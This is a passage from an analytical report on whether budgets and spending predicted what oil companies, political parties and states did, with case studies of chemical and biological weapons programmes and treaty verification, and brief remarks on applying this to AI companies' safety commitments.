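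The companies, especially BP and Shell, wrote much more about "climate", "low-carbon" and "transition" over time. Their strategies also shifted towards clean energy, but consisted mostly of pledges rather than actions, and their business still depended on fossil fuels. According to a 2022 summary from Kyoto University, where Trencher works, none of the four showed a lasting fall in its oil and gas reserves or its sales of refined oil, and their investment in clean energy was insignificant compared with total capital spending. The researchers concluded that accusations of greenwashing, meaning false claims to be environmentally responsible, appeared well founded.

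The spending data were the weakest part of the study. None of the companies published what it spent on clean energy, so the researchers used estimates from outside firms, and the figures for clean energy's share of capital spending stop in 2018. Trencher explained in Kyoto University's Japanese summary that each company also defined clean energy differently. *Are oil majors going clean or just greenwashing?* (2022), an excerpt from the study, suggests that others define a standard and build a consistent yearly record. An outsider comparing AI companies' safety spending would likewise first have to decide what counts as safety.

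The study also did not test prediction, because it compared words with investments over the same period and counted investment as part of the behaviour it examined. A test of prediction would have used the pledges and budgets of, say, 2015 to forecast what each company did by 2020.

Later events at two of the companies fit the investment record better than the pledges. In February 2023 BP reduced its planned 2030 cut in oil and gas output from 40 per cent to 25 per cent. Two years later it dropped the cut and announced plans to raise output. In March 2024 Shell loosened its 2030 target for reducing carbon intensity (emissions per unit of energy sold) from 20 per cent to 15 to 20 per cent, and dropped its 2035 target. But these are only two cases, and energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which gave even a company with sincere plans a reason to change them.

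### Party platforms and federal budgets

Budge and Hofferbert (1990), in *Mandates and Policy Outputs*, found strong links between American party platforms and federal spending from 1948 to 1985, even though few voters read the platforms and no law obliges a president to follow them. They sorted the platforms' sentences into 54 subjects and compared the space each party gave a subject with that subject's later share of the budget.

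Their preferred model covered 12 policy areas:

*S* = *a* + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃(*R* × *P*) + *b*₄(*D* × (1 − *P*))

Here *S* is an area's share of federal spending two years later, in the first budget a new president can influence. *R* and *D* are the percentages of the Republican and Democratic platforms that deal with the area, and *P* is 1 under a Republican president and 0 under a Democrat. The effect of the Republican platform after a Republican victory is therefore *b*₁ + *b*₃. For education, this sum was about 0.38, so a platform that devoted 10 percentage points more of its text to education was associated with a rise of about 3.8 points in education's share of the budget.

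Gary King and Michael Laver reproduced the original article's results from the same data but disputed its interpretation of them. *Party Platforms, Mandates, and Government Spending* (King, Laver and colleagues, 1993) contains both their criticism and a reply. King and Laver first calculated the uncertainty of the combined effects, which the original article had not reported. Of the 24 effects, one for each of two parties in 12 areas, only ten were clearly positive, meaning at least two standard errors above zero.

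Their larger objection concerned trends. Social security's share of the budget rose for decades while defence's share fell, and two series that both drift over time can match closely without any connection. Each platform also lasts for a whole presidential term, so 36 annual budgets contained little more information about platforms than nine terms did. The original model assumed, in addition, that a new president gets the desired budget at once. King and Laver allowed for gradual change:

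*S*ₜ = (1 − *α*)*S*ₜ₋₁ + *αS*\*

*S*ₜ₋₁ is last year's share, *S*\* is the share the winning party wants, and *α* is the fraction of the gap between them closed in a year. If an area has 10 per cent of the budget, the party wants 14 per cent and *α* is a quarter, the new share is 11 per cent. Once King and Laver included past spending in this way, only four of the 24 effects remained clearly positive, and chance alone would have produced about one. One of the four was hard to believe, because it implied that emphasis on defence raised military spending about 15 times as much under Democrats as under Republicans.

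Budge, Hofferbert and their colleague Michael McDonald replied that they were claiming an association, though they had sometimes used causal language. They conceded that the association came almost entirely from shared trends, but argued that such trends were part of what voters are promised. They also objected that the new model controlled for the previous year's budget, which hides some of a platform's effect because the platform influences budgets throughout a presidential term. Their best argument was that if platforms made no difference to spending, the winner's and loser's platforms should have predicted it equally well. In fact, the winner's emphases tended to go with higher spending, while the loser's often went with lower spending.

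King and Laver remained unconvinced. In 1993 they had accepted that a weaker and subtler connection probably existed. In *Many Publications, But Still No Evidence* (1999), they compared a non-causal link between platforms and budgets to the chance correlation between the winner of baseball's World Series and the party that wins the presidency.

The dispute over cause matters less to a forecaster than it did to them, because a statement can be a useful warning even if it causes nothing. The reply therefore partly succeeds, and the study is evidence against treating political statements as empty. But a forecaster can also see last year's budget, and in King and Laver's second model the platforms add little to what that budget already predicts. A fair test on weapons would also need to control for the previous year's budget, because if a programme has been funded for ten years, a forecaster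 can predict an eleventh without knowing anyone's intentions.

### What carries over to weapons and AI

The party-platform study doesn't establish that promises of restraint are reliable. Parties mostly use platforms to say what they want to do, and voters can see whether a new school programme appears. A promise not to build a weapon is harder to check, especially if the weapon would be secret. The oil study also doesn't establish that military budgets are more reliable than military statements. In both studies, the researchers tried to explain spending, among other things, and didn't use it to predict a later act such as deployment.

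The Army and GAO figures connect funding to a later outcome, but for weapons the Pentagon openly wanted. Based on these figures, an American weapon that enters engineering development is more likely than not to reach production, although a substantial minority will fail. The figures cannot show how much a promise of restraint should lower that estimate, because they do not separate programmes with such a promise from those without one. They also come from a single country with unusually open accounts.

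There is even less evidence for AI. Researchers have used companies' own disclosures to score how well they kept their 2023 commitments to the White House, but they did not test whether spending would have predicted the scores. Such a test could be much faster for AI than for weapons, since a company can train and release a model within a year. Researchers would need to know how each company had divided its compute before the release, and companies do not routinely publish that.

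## Did spending on chemical weapons predict their production and use?

The history of chemical weapons allows a close comparison of promises, spending and outcomes over decades, though it has too few cases for a fair test. The American programme is the easiest to follow because Congress voted repeatedly on its funding and the government has since declassified internal papers.

### The American halt and restart

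On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and repeated an older promise that the United States would never use lethal chemical weapons first. The *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) extends that promise to incapacitating chemicals but contains no promise to stop making or researching chemical weapons.

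The United States did stop making them that year. The *National Security Decision Memo* (1969), a draft from a week before the speech, would have ended production of all lethal agents but let the president decide whether to make binary munitions once researchers had shown that they worked. A binary shell carries two less dangerous ingredients that mix into a nerve agent in flight, which makes it safer to store and move. The halt therefore left room for new production from the start, though outsiders couldn't read the memo. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Deterring Chemical War* (1983), a paper arguing for new weapons, the Army had always meant the halt to be temporary.

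In 1974 the Pentagon asked for money to equip a binary shell plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. A background paper by the National Security Council (1976) gives the early requests, and the Heritage Foundation gives those for 1981 and 1983. The 1984 figure comes from Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 186* (1983) and the later ones from GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990).

| Fiscal year | Sum | Purpose | What happened |
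|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $5.8m | Plant equipment | The House removed it, 214–186 |
| 1976 | $8.8m | Plant equipment | Congress removed it |
| 1978 | $15.3m | Plant | The administration dropped the Army's request |
| 1981 | $3.15m, then $20m | Plant | Congress added the first sum unasked and approved the second |
| 1983 | $54m | First production | Congress removed it |
| 1984 | $114.6m | Production | The House refused, the Senate agreed |
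| 1986 | $20.1m | Shells | Congress approved it with conditions |
| 1987 | $52.3m | Shells | Approved |
| 1988 | $59.3m | Shells | Approved |
| 1989 | $45.5m | Shells | Approved |
| 1990 | $47.0m | Shells | Approved, but the Army never placed the orders |
| 1991 | $74.3m | Shells | The Pentagon withdrew the request |

The Pentagon's requests for a binary weapons plant in the 1970s did not reflect an agreed plan. At a White House meeting in January 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger concluded that everyone present opposed producing binary weapons except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The State Department's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting* show that the deputy defence secretary, William Clements, agreed with this summary and opposed production himself. Yet the Pentagon had asked for the plant in 1974 and asked again for fiscal 1976.

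Officials also disagreed about how the Soviet Union would interpret a plant. Supporters told the National Security Council that it would show American resolve and so give Moscow a reason to negotiate. Opponents feared that Soviet leaders would conclude Washington was not serious about a ban. According to the council's paper, the Army's request "does not presume a commitment to produce binary munitions".

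In 1975 Congress prohibited production unless the president certified that it was essential to the national interest. Jimmy Carter's administration did not request money for a plant. But the Navy kept spending about $2 million a year on the Bigeye, a binary bomb that the Pentagon had revived in 1976, according to GAO's *Reporting on Chemical Testing of the Bigeye Binary Chemical Bomb* (1984). In 1980 Congress itself added $3.15 million to the budget to start building a plant at Pine Bluff. Biddle wrote in *Restocking the Chemical Arsenal* that it did so without public debate.

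Ronald Reagan's administration sent Congress a certification in February 1982 and asked for production money. The House refused for three years. The Senate approved the weapons in July 1983 only because Vice-President George Bush broke a tie, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate backs request for making nerve gas* reported. Bush had to break another tie in November. The House authorised production in June 1985 by 229 votes to 196, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985).

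Even then, Congress withheld the first money for shells until October 1986 and set conditions for its release, including NATO approval, which Hamm (1986) lists in *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal*. In August 1986 the House voted 210–209 to bar purchases for another year, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 750* (1986). Reagan signed the final certification in October 1987. Production began on 16 December, less than a week after he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed at a summit to negotiate a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile*.

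### How early could an outsider have foreseen it?

An outsider who predicted production from the 1974 request would have been right, but only after 13 years. The 1980 plant funding was a better sign because Congress had approved construction, and it still came seven years before production began. It was also easy to miss, because the $3.15 million was about 1 per cent of the $259 million that the United States spent on all its chemical warfare programmes in fiscal 1981, by the Heritage Foundation's figures.

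Total spending was a worse guide than that one small budget line. It fell from $145.5 million in 1972 to $111 million in 1978, while the Army was asking for its plant and the Navy revived its bomb. It had climbed to $705 million by 1983, but the administration planned to spend roughly 70 per cent of its chemical budget on protecting troops and only about 10 per cent on buying new munitions.

From 1982, readers of official statements had as much warning as readers of budgets, because Reagan was publicly asking for the weapons. Nixon had also not promised to end production permanently. The restart is therefore a poor example of spending exposing a false promise. The House vote was the hardest thing to predict, and no one could reliably predict it from the president's statements or the Pentagon's requests.

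Budgets did not predict the programme's end. For fiscal 1991 the Pentagon requested $74.3 million for shells, 58 per cent more than Congress had approved for 1990. On 1 June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Gorbachev agreed to stop production. Defence Secretary Dick Cheney withdrew the request the next month, along with one for $66.7 million for the Bigeye, which was still awaiting tests. The Army had paid out only $123.4 million of the $224.2 million that Congress had approved for the shells since 1986, and its contractor was behind on deliveries.

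The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output* reported that the Pentagon still wanted most of a $27.8 million research request for a chemical rocket warhead and would mothball the factories rather than demolish them. An outsider might have taken this as preparation to restart production a second time. The United States did not restart it, and finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023.

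### The programme behind the Soviet announcement

In April 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons. Moscow had never admitted to having any before that year. *Display of Soviet chemical weapons* (The Press, 1987) reports that it put some on display in October, and that a Soviet general told reporters this proved the country was hiding nothing. In December the foreign ministry said Soviet stocks did not exceed 50,000 tons and claimed that this matched the American arsenal. The United States acknowledged about 25,000 tons in 1990.

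Chemists in Moscow developed new nerve agents in a secret programme called Foliant. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked for almost three decades at the institute responsible, and a colleague revealed the programme in a newspaper article in September 1992. According to Clarke's *Secret trial of Russian scientist*, they wrote that researchers had until recently continued to develop and test a poison suitable for new binary weapons. The authorities tried Mirzayanov in a closed court. Other scientists told the Baltimore Sun that the research had never stopped, even as Russia joined other countries in presenting a treaty to ban chemical weapons (report reproduced in Lowry, 2018).

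The disclosure shows that the general's assurance was false, but it does not prove the same of Gorbachev's announcement. The announcement was about production, whereas Foliant, as these reports describe it, consisted of research, development and testing. Clarke adds that Gorbachev and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had both pledged to respect agreements that also covered development.

Published budgets could not have revealed Foliant, because the Soviet government denied having chemical weapons and would not have itemised spending on them. Outsiders had to estimate the Soviet effort from other evidence, and Western speculation about the stockpile ran from 250,000 to 700,000 tons. In May 1982 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised several administrations, told senators that nobody knew whether the Soviet stockpile was larger or smaller than the American one, or whether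 it had grown much since 1969. His testimony was printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Binary Chemical Weapons* (1983). A year after he testified, the Heritage Foundation described an "unprecedented buildup".

This secrecy made comparisons of visible spending unfair to the more open country. When American production began in 1987, the Soviet foreign ministry could call it an attempt to "torpedo" disarmament, because Congress had been arguing about the Pine Bluff plant in public since 1974. Moscow had no similar public debate for Americans to cite. Anyone relying on published budgets would have concluded that only the United States was working on a new generation of chemical weapons.

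### Large stocks and little use in the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the first use of chemical weapons in war but allowed countries to make and store them, and many did so on a huge scale. The United States produced roughly 146,000 tons of chemical agents between 1940 and 1945 and used none of it in combat, according to the Department of War's *DoW Recovered Chemical Warfare Material (RCWM) Program*. Britain and Germany also held large stocks, but the main European belligerents did not use gas against each other in battle, so production did not predict battlefield use by these countries.

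Fear of retaliation is the best-known explanation. In May 1942, British prime minister Winston Churchill threatened in a radio broadcast to gas German cities if Germany used chemical weapons against the Soviet Union. The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* credits such threats, not morality, with keeping British and German gas in storage, and quotes Churchill privately calling moral objections absurd. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied policy, also concludes that only enemy use would have triggered Allied use.

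Germany was also less ready for chemical warfare than its factories suggested. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, notes that many of the newest agents did not exist in deliverable form when the war began. Apart from the fear of retaliation, quick victories with conventional weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials then lowered the priority of gas. In a study of wartime restraints, Frederic Brown also cites public opposition to gas and the difficulty of protecting civilians, and he calls the legal restraint "tenuous".

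Unreadiness matters for any test based on spending, because money can buy a stockpile that an army can't use. At the 1975 White House meeting, officials told Kissinger that 2 per cent of American chemical weapons were in Germany, 6 per cent were on a Pacific island and nearly all the rest were in Colorado and Utah, four or five days away from a war. Kissinger called the result "a weapon we really can't use".

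Other scholars argue that fear and unreadiness are not enough to explain the restraint. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, hold that deterrence alone can't explain why chemical weapons went unused and that shared ideas about acceptable conduct also mattered. The American Legion's *The World's Red Line* points to scores of wars in which a country with chemical weapons did not use them against an enemy that had none. It also cites the American general Alden Waitt, who considered gas the most promising weapon against Japanese troops in caves. The United States did not use gas against them, despite heavy losses.

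Elsewhere, countries did use gas. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), an American interagency paper, lists attacks by Italy in Ethiopia, Japan in China, and Egypt in Yemen in the 1960s. The victims had little or no ability to retaliate in kind, which supports deterrence as an explanation and counts against the idea that a moral rule protected everyone equally. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that the rule protected some peoples and not others, and notes that European powers stayed silent when Spain used mustard gas in Morocco. Both explanations predict restraint in Europe, so the European war can't show which was more important. American restraint in the Pacific is harder to explain by deterrence alone, though Japan could still have gassed Allied troops.

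Under any of these explanations, spending was a good guide to capability, at least where outsiders could see the spending, but a poor guide to use. Stocks and factories showed which countries might soon be able to wage chemical war. Whether they would depended largely on whether the enemy could retaliate, the state of their own forces and what their leaders thought acceptable, none of which appears in a chemical weapons budget.

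Knowing about a purchase is more useful when the intended target is also known. At the same 1975 meeting, Vernon Walters of the Central Intelligence Agency reported that Iraq had bought and installed a plant to make nerve agent, which it wanted to use against the Kurds. Iraqi forces attacked Kurdish civilians with chemical weapons in 1988. The plant was evidence that Iraq was acquiring the means to make chemical weapons, but the warning about the Kurds came from intelligence on Iraq's intentions.

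In the decades after 1969, American promises of no first use matched the country's conduct better than a forecast based on its stockpile would have. This is only modest evidence that the promises restrained the United States, because it had nuclear and conventional weapons for most purposes and seldom had a strong reason to use gas.

### Inspecting sites instead of budgets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes its checks as the "most extensive and intrusive" of any arms control treaty, because they extend to civilian factories as well as government sites.

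Each member declares its weapons, its production plants and the parts of its chemical industry that the treaty covers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, then checks the declarations through inspections and monitors the destruction of weapons. It has about 500 staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. Inspectors also account for material. If a country declares 1,000 tonnes of an agent and inspectors have watched it destroy 600, they should find 400 in its stores. A shortfall or a surplus means something is wrong with the declaration.

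The American programme shows why checking budgets would have been a poor substitute for inspections. The decisive construction money was a few million dollars, and most of the chemical budget paid for protective work, which the treaty allows. Inspectors can count shells and examine plants without deciding what the money was for. Because the treaty bans possession, they also don't have to predict whether the owner intends to use the weapons.

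The system has failed on undeclared weapons because its accounting covers only what a country declares. In 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. The next year attackers in Britain poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which Mirzayanov had exposed, as Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia’s Novichok ‘conspiracy’* (2018) recounts.

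Syria is the clearest failure. It joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American airstrikes and declared 41 facilities at 23 sites. According to Al-Bab (2025), the declared chemicals left the country in 2014 for destruction, and the OPCW verified that the declared plants were dismantled. The verification covered only what the government had chosen to declare, though some people on social media took it to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

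From 2014 onwards the OPCW reported that it could not confirm Syria's declaration, and it drew up a list of 26 unresolved issues. Inspectors knew that the declaration was unreliable, but this was not enough to locate any missing weapons. In June 2025, six months after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad, 19 of the issues were still open, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). By January 2026 the OPCW had information about more than 100 suspected sites, beyond the 26 sites Syria had declared by then.

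Syria's new government gave inspectors documents and access, and in May 2026 the OPCW reported that its team had found dozens of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Some were of the type that killed civilians in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in 2013. The OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, said the find confirmed that Assad's government had withheld information and tried to mislead inspectors. Proving this took inspectors 12 years and a change of government. In June 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that Syria must now formally declare the weapons and destroy them under OPCW supervision, and that inspectors had more sites to visit, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

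## Could outsiders have read biological weapons programmes from their budgets?

Outsiders have even less to count with biological weapons than with chemical weapons. Organisms multiply, so a state does not need to store thousands of tons of them, and a laboratory that develops weapons can look much like one that develops vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Unlike the later chemical treaty, it set up no inspectorate, so spending was one of the few things a suspicious government could hope to examine.

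### The American programme ends

By the late 1960s the US Army had biological agents loaded into bomblets and spray tanks and stored in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff Arsenal. The programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years of work when President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Nixon's statement was a better guide to the programme's future than those 25 years of funding, which would have led a forecaster to expect the weapons to stay in service.

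Spending then changed to match the promise. Between 1970 and 1972 the government destroyed its agents and munitions while American and foreign journalists watched (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The National Cancer Institute took over laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the Army's main biological research site, and a federal toxicology centre moved into buildings at Pine Bluff. This was a credible signal, because a government that meant to keep the weapons would have lost far more by destroying them than one that had given them up. But the Army continued defensive research at Fort Detrick, so biological spending never fell to zero, and outsiders still had to judge what the remaining money was for.

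In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still had about 11 grams of a toxin that it should have destroyed under Nixon's orders. Keeping a few containers in a vault cost almost nothing, so the breach left no trace in any budget. Investigators found the containers by questioning officials and searching the agency's records and stores.

### How Moscow read the renunciation

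In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. Petrovsky complained about the "superficiality" of the visit. Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, noted that the conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw a building much as the Army had left it.

At briefings in secret laboratories, the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons. It usually said that the Pentagon had closed its own sites and moved the work to universities and companies. American openness did not disprove this and even provided material for the accusation. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States had long been researching "genetic weapons", citing Pentagon appropriations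 documents from 1963 and 1970.

It is unclear how many Soviet leaders believed that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known from their raw reports that the programme had ended, though they did not necessarily tell others. Soviet military intelligence also habitually exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals win funding. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Zilinskas and his co-author, Milton Leitenberg, think American intelligence operatives spread false stories of a continuing secret programme and may have spurred Soviet production by doing so.

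### Biopreparat

Soviet leaders decided to rebuild their biological weapons programme at about the time Nixon was closing the American one. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and some officers thought it ineffective. A top-secret edict of 1971 gave priority to modern biotechnology for military use and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that reported to a directorate of the Ministry of Defence. The Soviet Union signed the Convention in April 1972, as it was beginning what the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls a "massive expansion" of its offensive work.

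Some of the people who asked for the money had little interest in weapons. Stalin and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, had suppressed genetics, which left Soviet research far behind, and the prominent biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted to catch up. He reportedly said that the Party leadership would pay nothing for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. Former colleagues told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he used weapons to gain political power and research funds. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. An outsider who noticed the new institutes could therefore have explained them, with some truth, as civilian research.

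Estimates of the programme's size differ widely. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat* cites one estimate of 30,000 people at Biopreparat and 10,000 working directly for the Defence Ministry, and others of up to 100,000 in total. Kenneth Alibek, a former first deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, told Congress that Biopreparat had more than half of the programme's staff (Alibek, 1998, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*), but Zilinskas described the Defence Ministry's part as the larger one in a later article.

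Some of the disagreement is about whom to count. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* says that, besides five military sites, nearly 50 institutes and plants worked on weapons under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two ministries and Biopreparat. But the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* says that about 50 centres gave "all or part" of their work to the programme. If a microbiologist spent two days a week on weapons and three on vaccines, an analyst could count one weapons worker, two-fifths of one, or none.

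The cost is even harder to establish, because Russia keeps the programme's documents classified. An analyst could multiply the number of staff by an assumed cost per worker, but staff estimates range from 40,000 to 100,000, so the highest cost estimate would be two and a half times the lowest. Uncertainty about the value of the rouble would widen that range further.

### What Western governments saw and missed

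Western intelligence agencies saw fragments of the programme. In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. American officials suspected a leak, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. It was 1994 before an international team of scientists published strong evidence that the laboratory was the source.

Western intelligence agencies largely missed Biopreparat until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Few Soviet officials knew about the programme, because it was classified more highly than nuclear weapons. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former senior Soviet planners and analysts for a two-volume study of military strategy. Zilinskas found that the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in it.

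Soviet spending on biological weapons would have been much better evidence than the Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention, but nobody outside could see it. As with Soviet chemical weapons, the published accounts had no line for the programme, and the visible money went to institutes that did real civilian work. Outsiders learned about the programme from people who had worked in it.

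Outsiders without good access also suspected too many states. In a monograph for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, Leitenberg shows that American officials later reduced their estimates of how many states had offensive biological programmes.

### The admission of 1992 and the failed inspections

In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the Convention, and ordered it to stop. That September Russia, the United States and Britain signed a statement in which Russia promised the other two access to the facilities. The three countries exchanged visits to some non-military sites, but the Russian military did not open its biological institutes, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s.

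The visits therefore missed the part of the programme that outsiders knew least about. The defectors had come from Biopreparat and could not describe decisions made in the Defence Ministry because they had lacked the clearances. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials withdrew Yeltsin's admission and maintained that Soviet research had been purely defensive.

Spending cuts did give outsiders some reassurance in the 1990s. Former Soviet states cut or ended funding for the roughly 50 research and production centres, and thousands of weapons scientists lost their jobs or had too little work. A civilian institute that cannot pay its staff is unlikely to be running a large weapons programme. But outsiders could learn little from these cuts about the closed military laboratories, where Zilinskas feared in 2016 that Russia might restart weapons work.

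### Project Coast

South Africa ratified the Convention in 1975 and six years later began Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological programme. It was tiny compared with Biopreparat. In *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (2000), Gould and Folb count 120 employees at Delta G Scientific, which did the chemical work, and about 43 technical and professional staff at Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, which did the biological work. Both were front companies that looked private but depended on military contracts. A third company, Infladel, passed them money from a secret defence account.

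The biological work was aimed mainly at assassinating opponents of apartheid, not at fighting a war. Killing individuals takes little money, so a small budget would not have proved the programme harmless. The budget would also have understated the managers' ambitions. In 1987 they discussed enlarging Roodeplaat to produce biological agents on a larger scale, but they dropped the plan in 1989 for lack of funds.

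Even South Africa's own auditors could not tell what the money bought. *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002) describes an internal auditor who checked that the right people had signed each transfer and that the total stayed within budget, but never saw a breakdown of the money from the secret account. The external auditor relied on documents and the word of Wouter Basson, the military doctor who ran the project, and did not inspect the facilities. When the defence force's inspector-general asked for an independent audit, Basson advised against it on security grounds, and his argument for secrecy prevailed.

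Basson also moved funds through a series of European bank accounts to hide where they came from. Daniel Knobel, the general who managed the project, admitted that he could not follow its finances. The state later prosecuted Basson for fraud and other crimes, but a judge acquitted him of every charge in 2002.

A list of research projects revealed more than the accounts. Schalk van Rensburg, a scientist at Roodeplaat, discussed it in 1998 before the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era crimes. He said that 66 per cent of the 163 projects (about 108) concerned potentially lethal toxins, and that only 6 per cent of those (six or seven) involved treatments or ways of neutralising the toxins. An auditor with the same list could have seen this imbalance without knowing what any project cost.

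The timing of purchases could also mislead outsiders. In October 1992 the project's supervising committee decided to speed up foreign procurement because South Africa was about to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would make buying harder. An approaching ban can thus increase spending just before it takes effect, even if the state then stops.

By then the front companies were privately owned. According to the Mail & Guardian, insiders gained state assets worth more than R50 million by investing as little as R350,000. Roodeplaat's managing director told the commission that shares he had bought for R50,000 brought him R4 million. The sale ended the companies' research contracts, but Delta G made a final delivery of drugs to Basson in February 1993. A reader of the defence accounts might have dated the end of Delta G's involvement too early.

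### American biodefence after 2001

Much of the American biodefence programme's budget is public, but its purpose is open to dispute. On 4 September 2001 The New York Times reported on three secret projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, reportedly for about $1.6 million, to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. Defence intelligence officials planned to reproduce a modified bacterium that Russian scientists had described, to test the American vaccine against it. The bomblet tests and the Nevada plant used harmless substitutes for real agents.

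Weeks later, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from several hundred million dollars in fiscal 2001 to several billion a year. Most of it went on vaccines, medicines, public health and research grants. A reader could not have found the Nevada plant in totals of that size, or judged from a large rise or fall in the budget whether such projects were legal.

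The government argued that defenders cannot prepare for a weapon they do not understand. A working copy of a bomblet can show how far an agent would spread, and therefore where to put detectors and how much vaccine to buy. The Convention allows work on biological agents for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and officials held that all three projects had such purposes.

Critics replied that the permission covers agents but not weapons. The Convention separately bans munitions and delivery systems designed to use agents for hostile purposes, and contains no exception for building one to study it. Defenders could answer that a test model is not designed for hostile use, so the argument again depends on intentions. Clinton administration officials had disagreed about whether the bomblet was lawful.

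The dispute resumed over the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, a new federal laboratory at Fort Detrick. In 2004, Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel argued in *Biodefense Crossing the Line* that the laboratory's planned studies of possible threats could amount to developing weapons in the name of threat assessment. Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the Convention. The government maintained that the centre's work was defensive and that officials reviewed it for compliance.

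The critics had a good point about appearances, since the United States would have been alarmed to find a rival secretly testing bomblets. But in the 25 years since, no evidence has emerged that the United States used its biodefence money to rebuild an arsenal. Anyone who took the growth in funding as a sign of rearmament would have been wrong. Better evidence would have come from details like those in the Roodeplaat list, such as how many projects created new threats and how many tested protection, and from what the laboratories published and whom they allowed inside.

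### Declaring programmes and funding

Members of the Convention have tried to collect some of this detail from one another. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year, through what are called confidence-building measures, to prevent or reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to South Africa's *Confidence Building Measures* (2006). In 1991 they added forms on biological defence and on past programmes.

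The defence form is more specific than the reports in which some states disclose their general military budgets. It asks for:

- the aims of any biological defence programme and a summary of its main research
- total funding, where it comes from and what share goes to contractors
- the location, laboratory space and staff of each main facility
- each facility's funding for research, for development and for testing.

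States use Form F to declare offensive and defensive programmes since 1946. States should file by 15 April each year, but there is no penalty for failing to do so. About half of the Convention's members have filed in recent years, and the share was lower for most of the measures' history. Some governments publish their returns, while others share them only with fellow members.

South Africa's record shows that the forms achieve little without checks. The country never declared Project Coast's offensive biological work on Form F, even after the Truth and Reconciliation Commission had held public hearings on it. Rappert and Gould (2014), in *Biological Weapons Convention*, reviewed documents from the treaty's meetings between 2007 and 2012 and found little or no discussion of the omission. Officials and experts they interviewed guessed that 1 to 10 per cent of delegates knew about the programme.

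The interviews suggest that diplomats stayed silent because they feared criticism would look like a political attack or expose their own ignorance. Many also saw nothing to gain from challenging a country that had become a constructive member. Some did not regard the programme as offensive, because it mostly targeted domestic opponents and its weapons were for assassination. If governments disagree about what "offensive" means, two honest officials could fill in the same form differently.

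In their 2022 working paper *Verification and Transparency*, Rappert, Tandwa and Gould argue that other governments trusted South Africa's compliance probably because of its change of government and active part in treaty meetings, and that this trust did not depend on disclosure about Project Coast. Nicolas Isla's 2006 review of declarations of past programmes also found that countries that steadily supported the Convention were not always open about their past.

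Another weakness is that a state can honestly report a large total and leave out the small item that others would most want to discuss. The United States was one of the more forthcoming members, but it did not include the three American projects in its annual returns.

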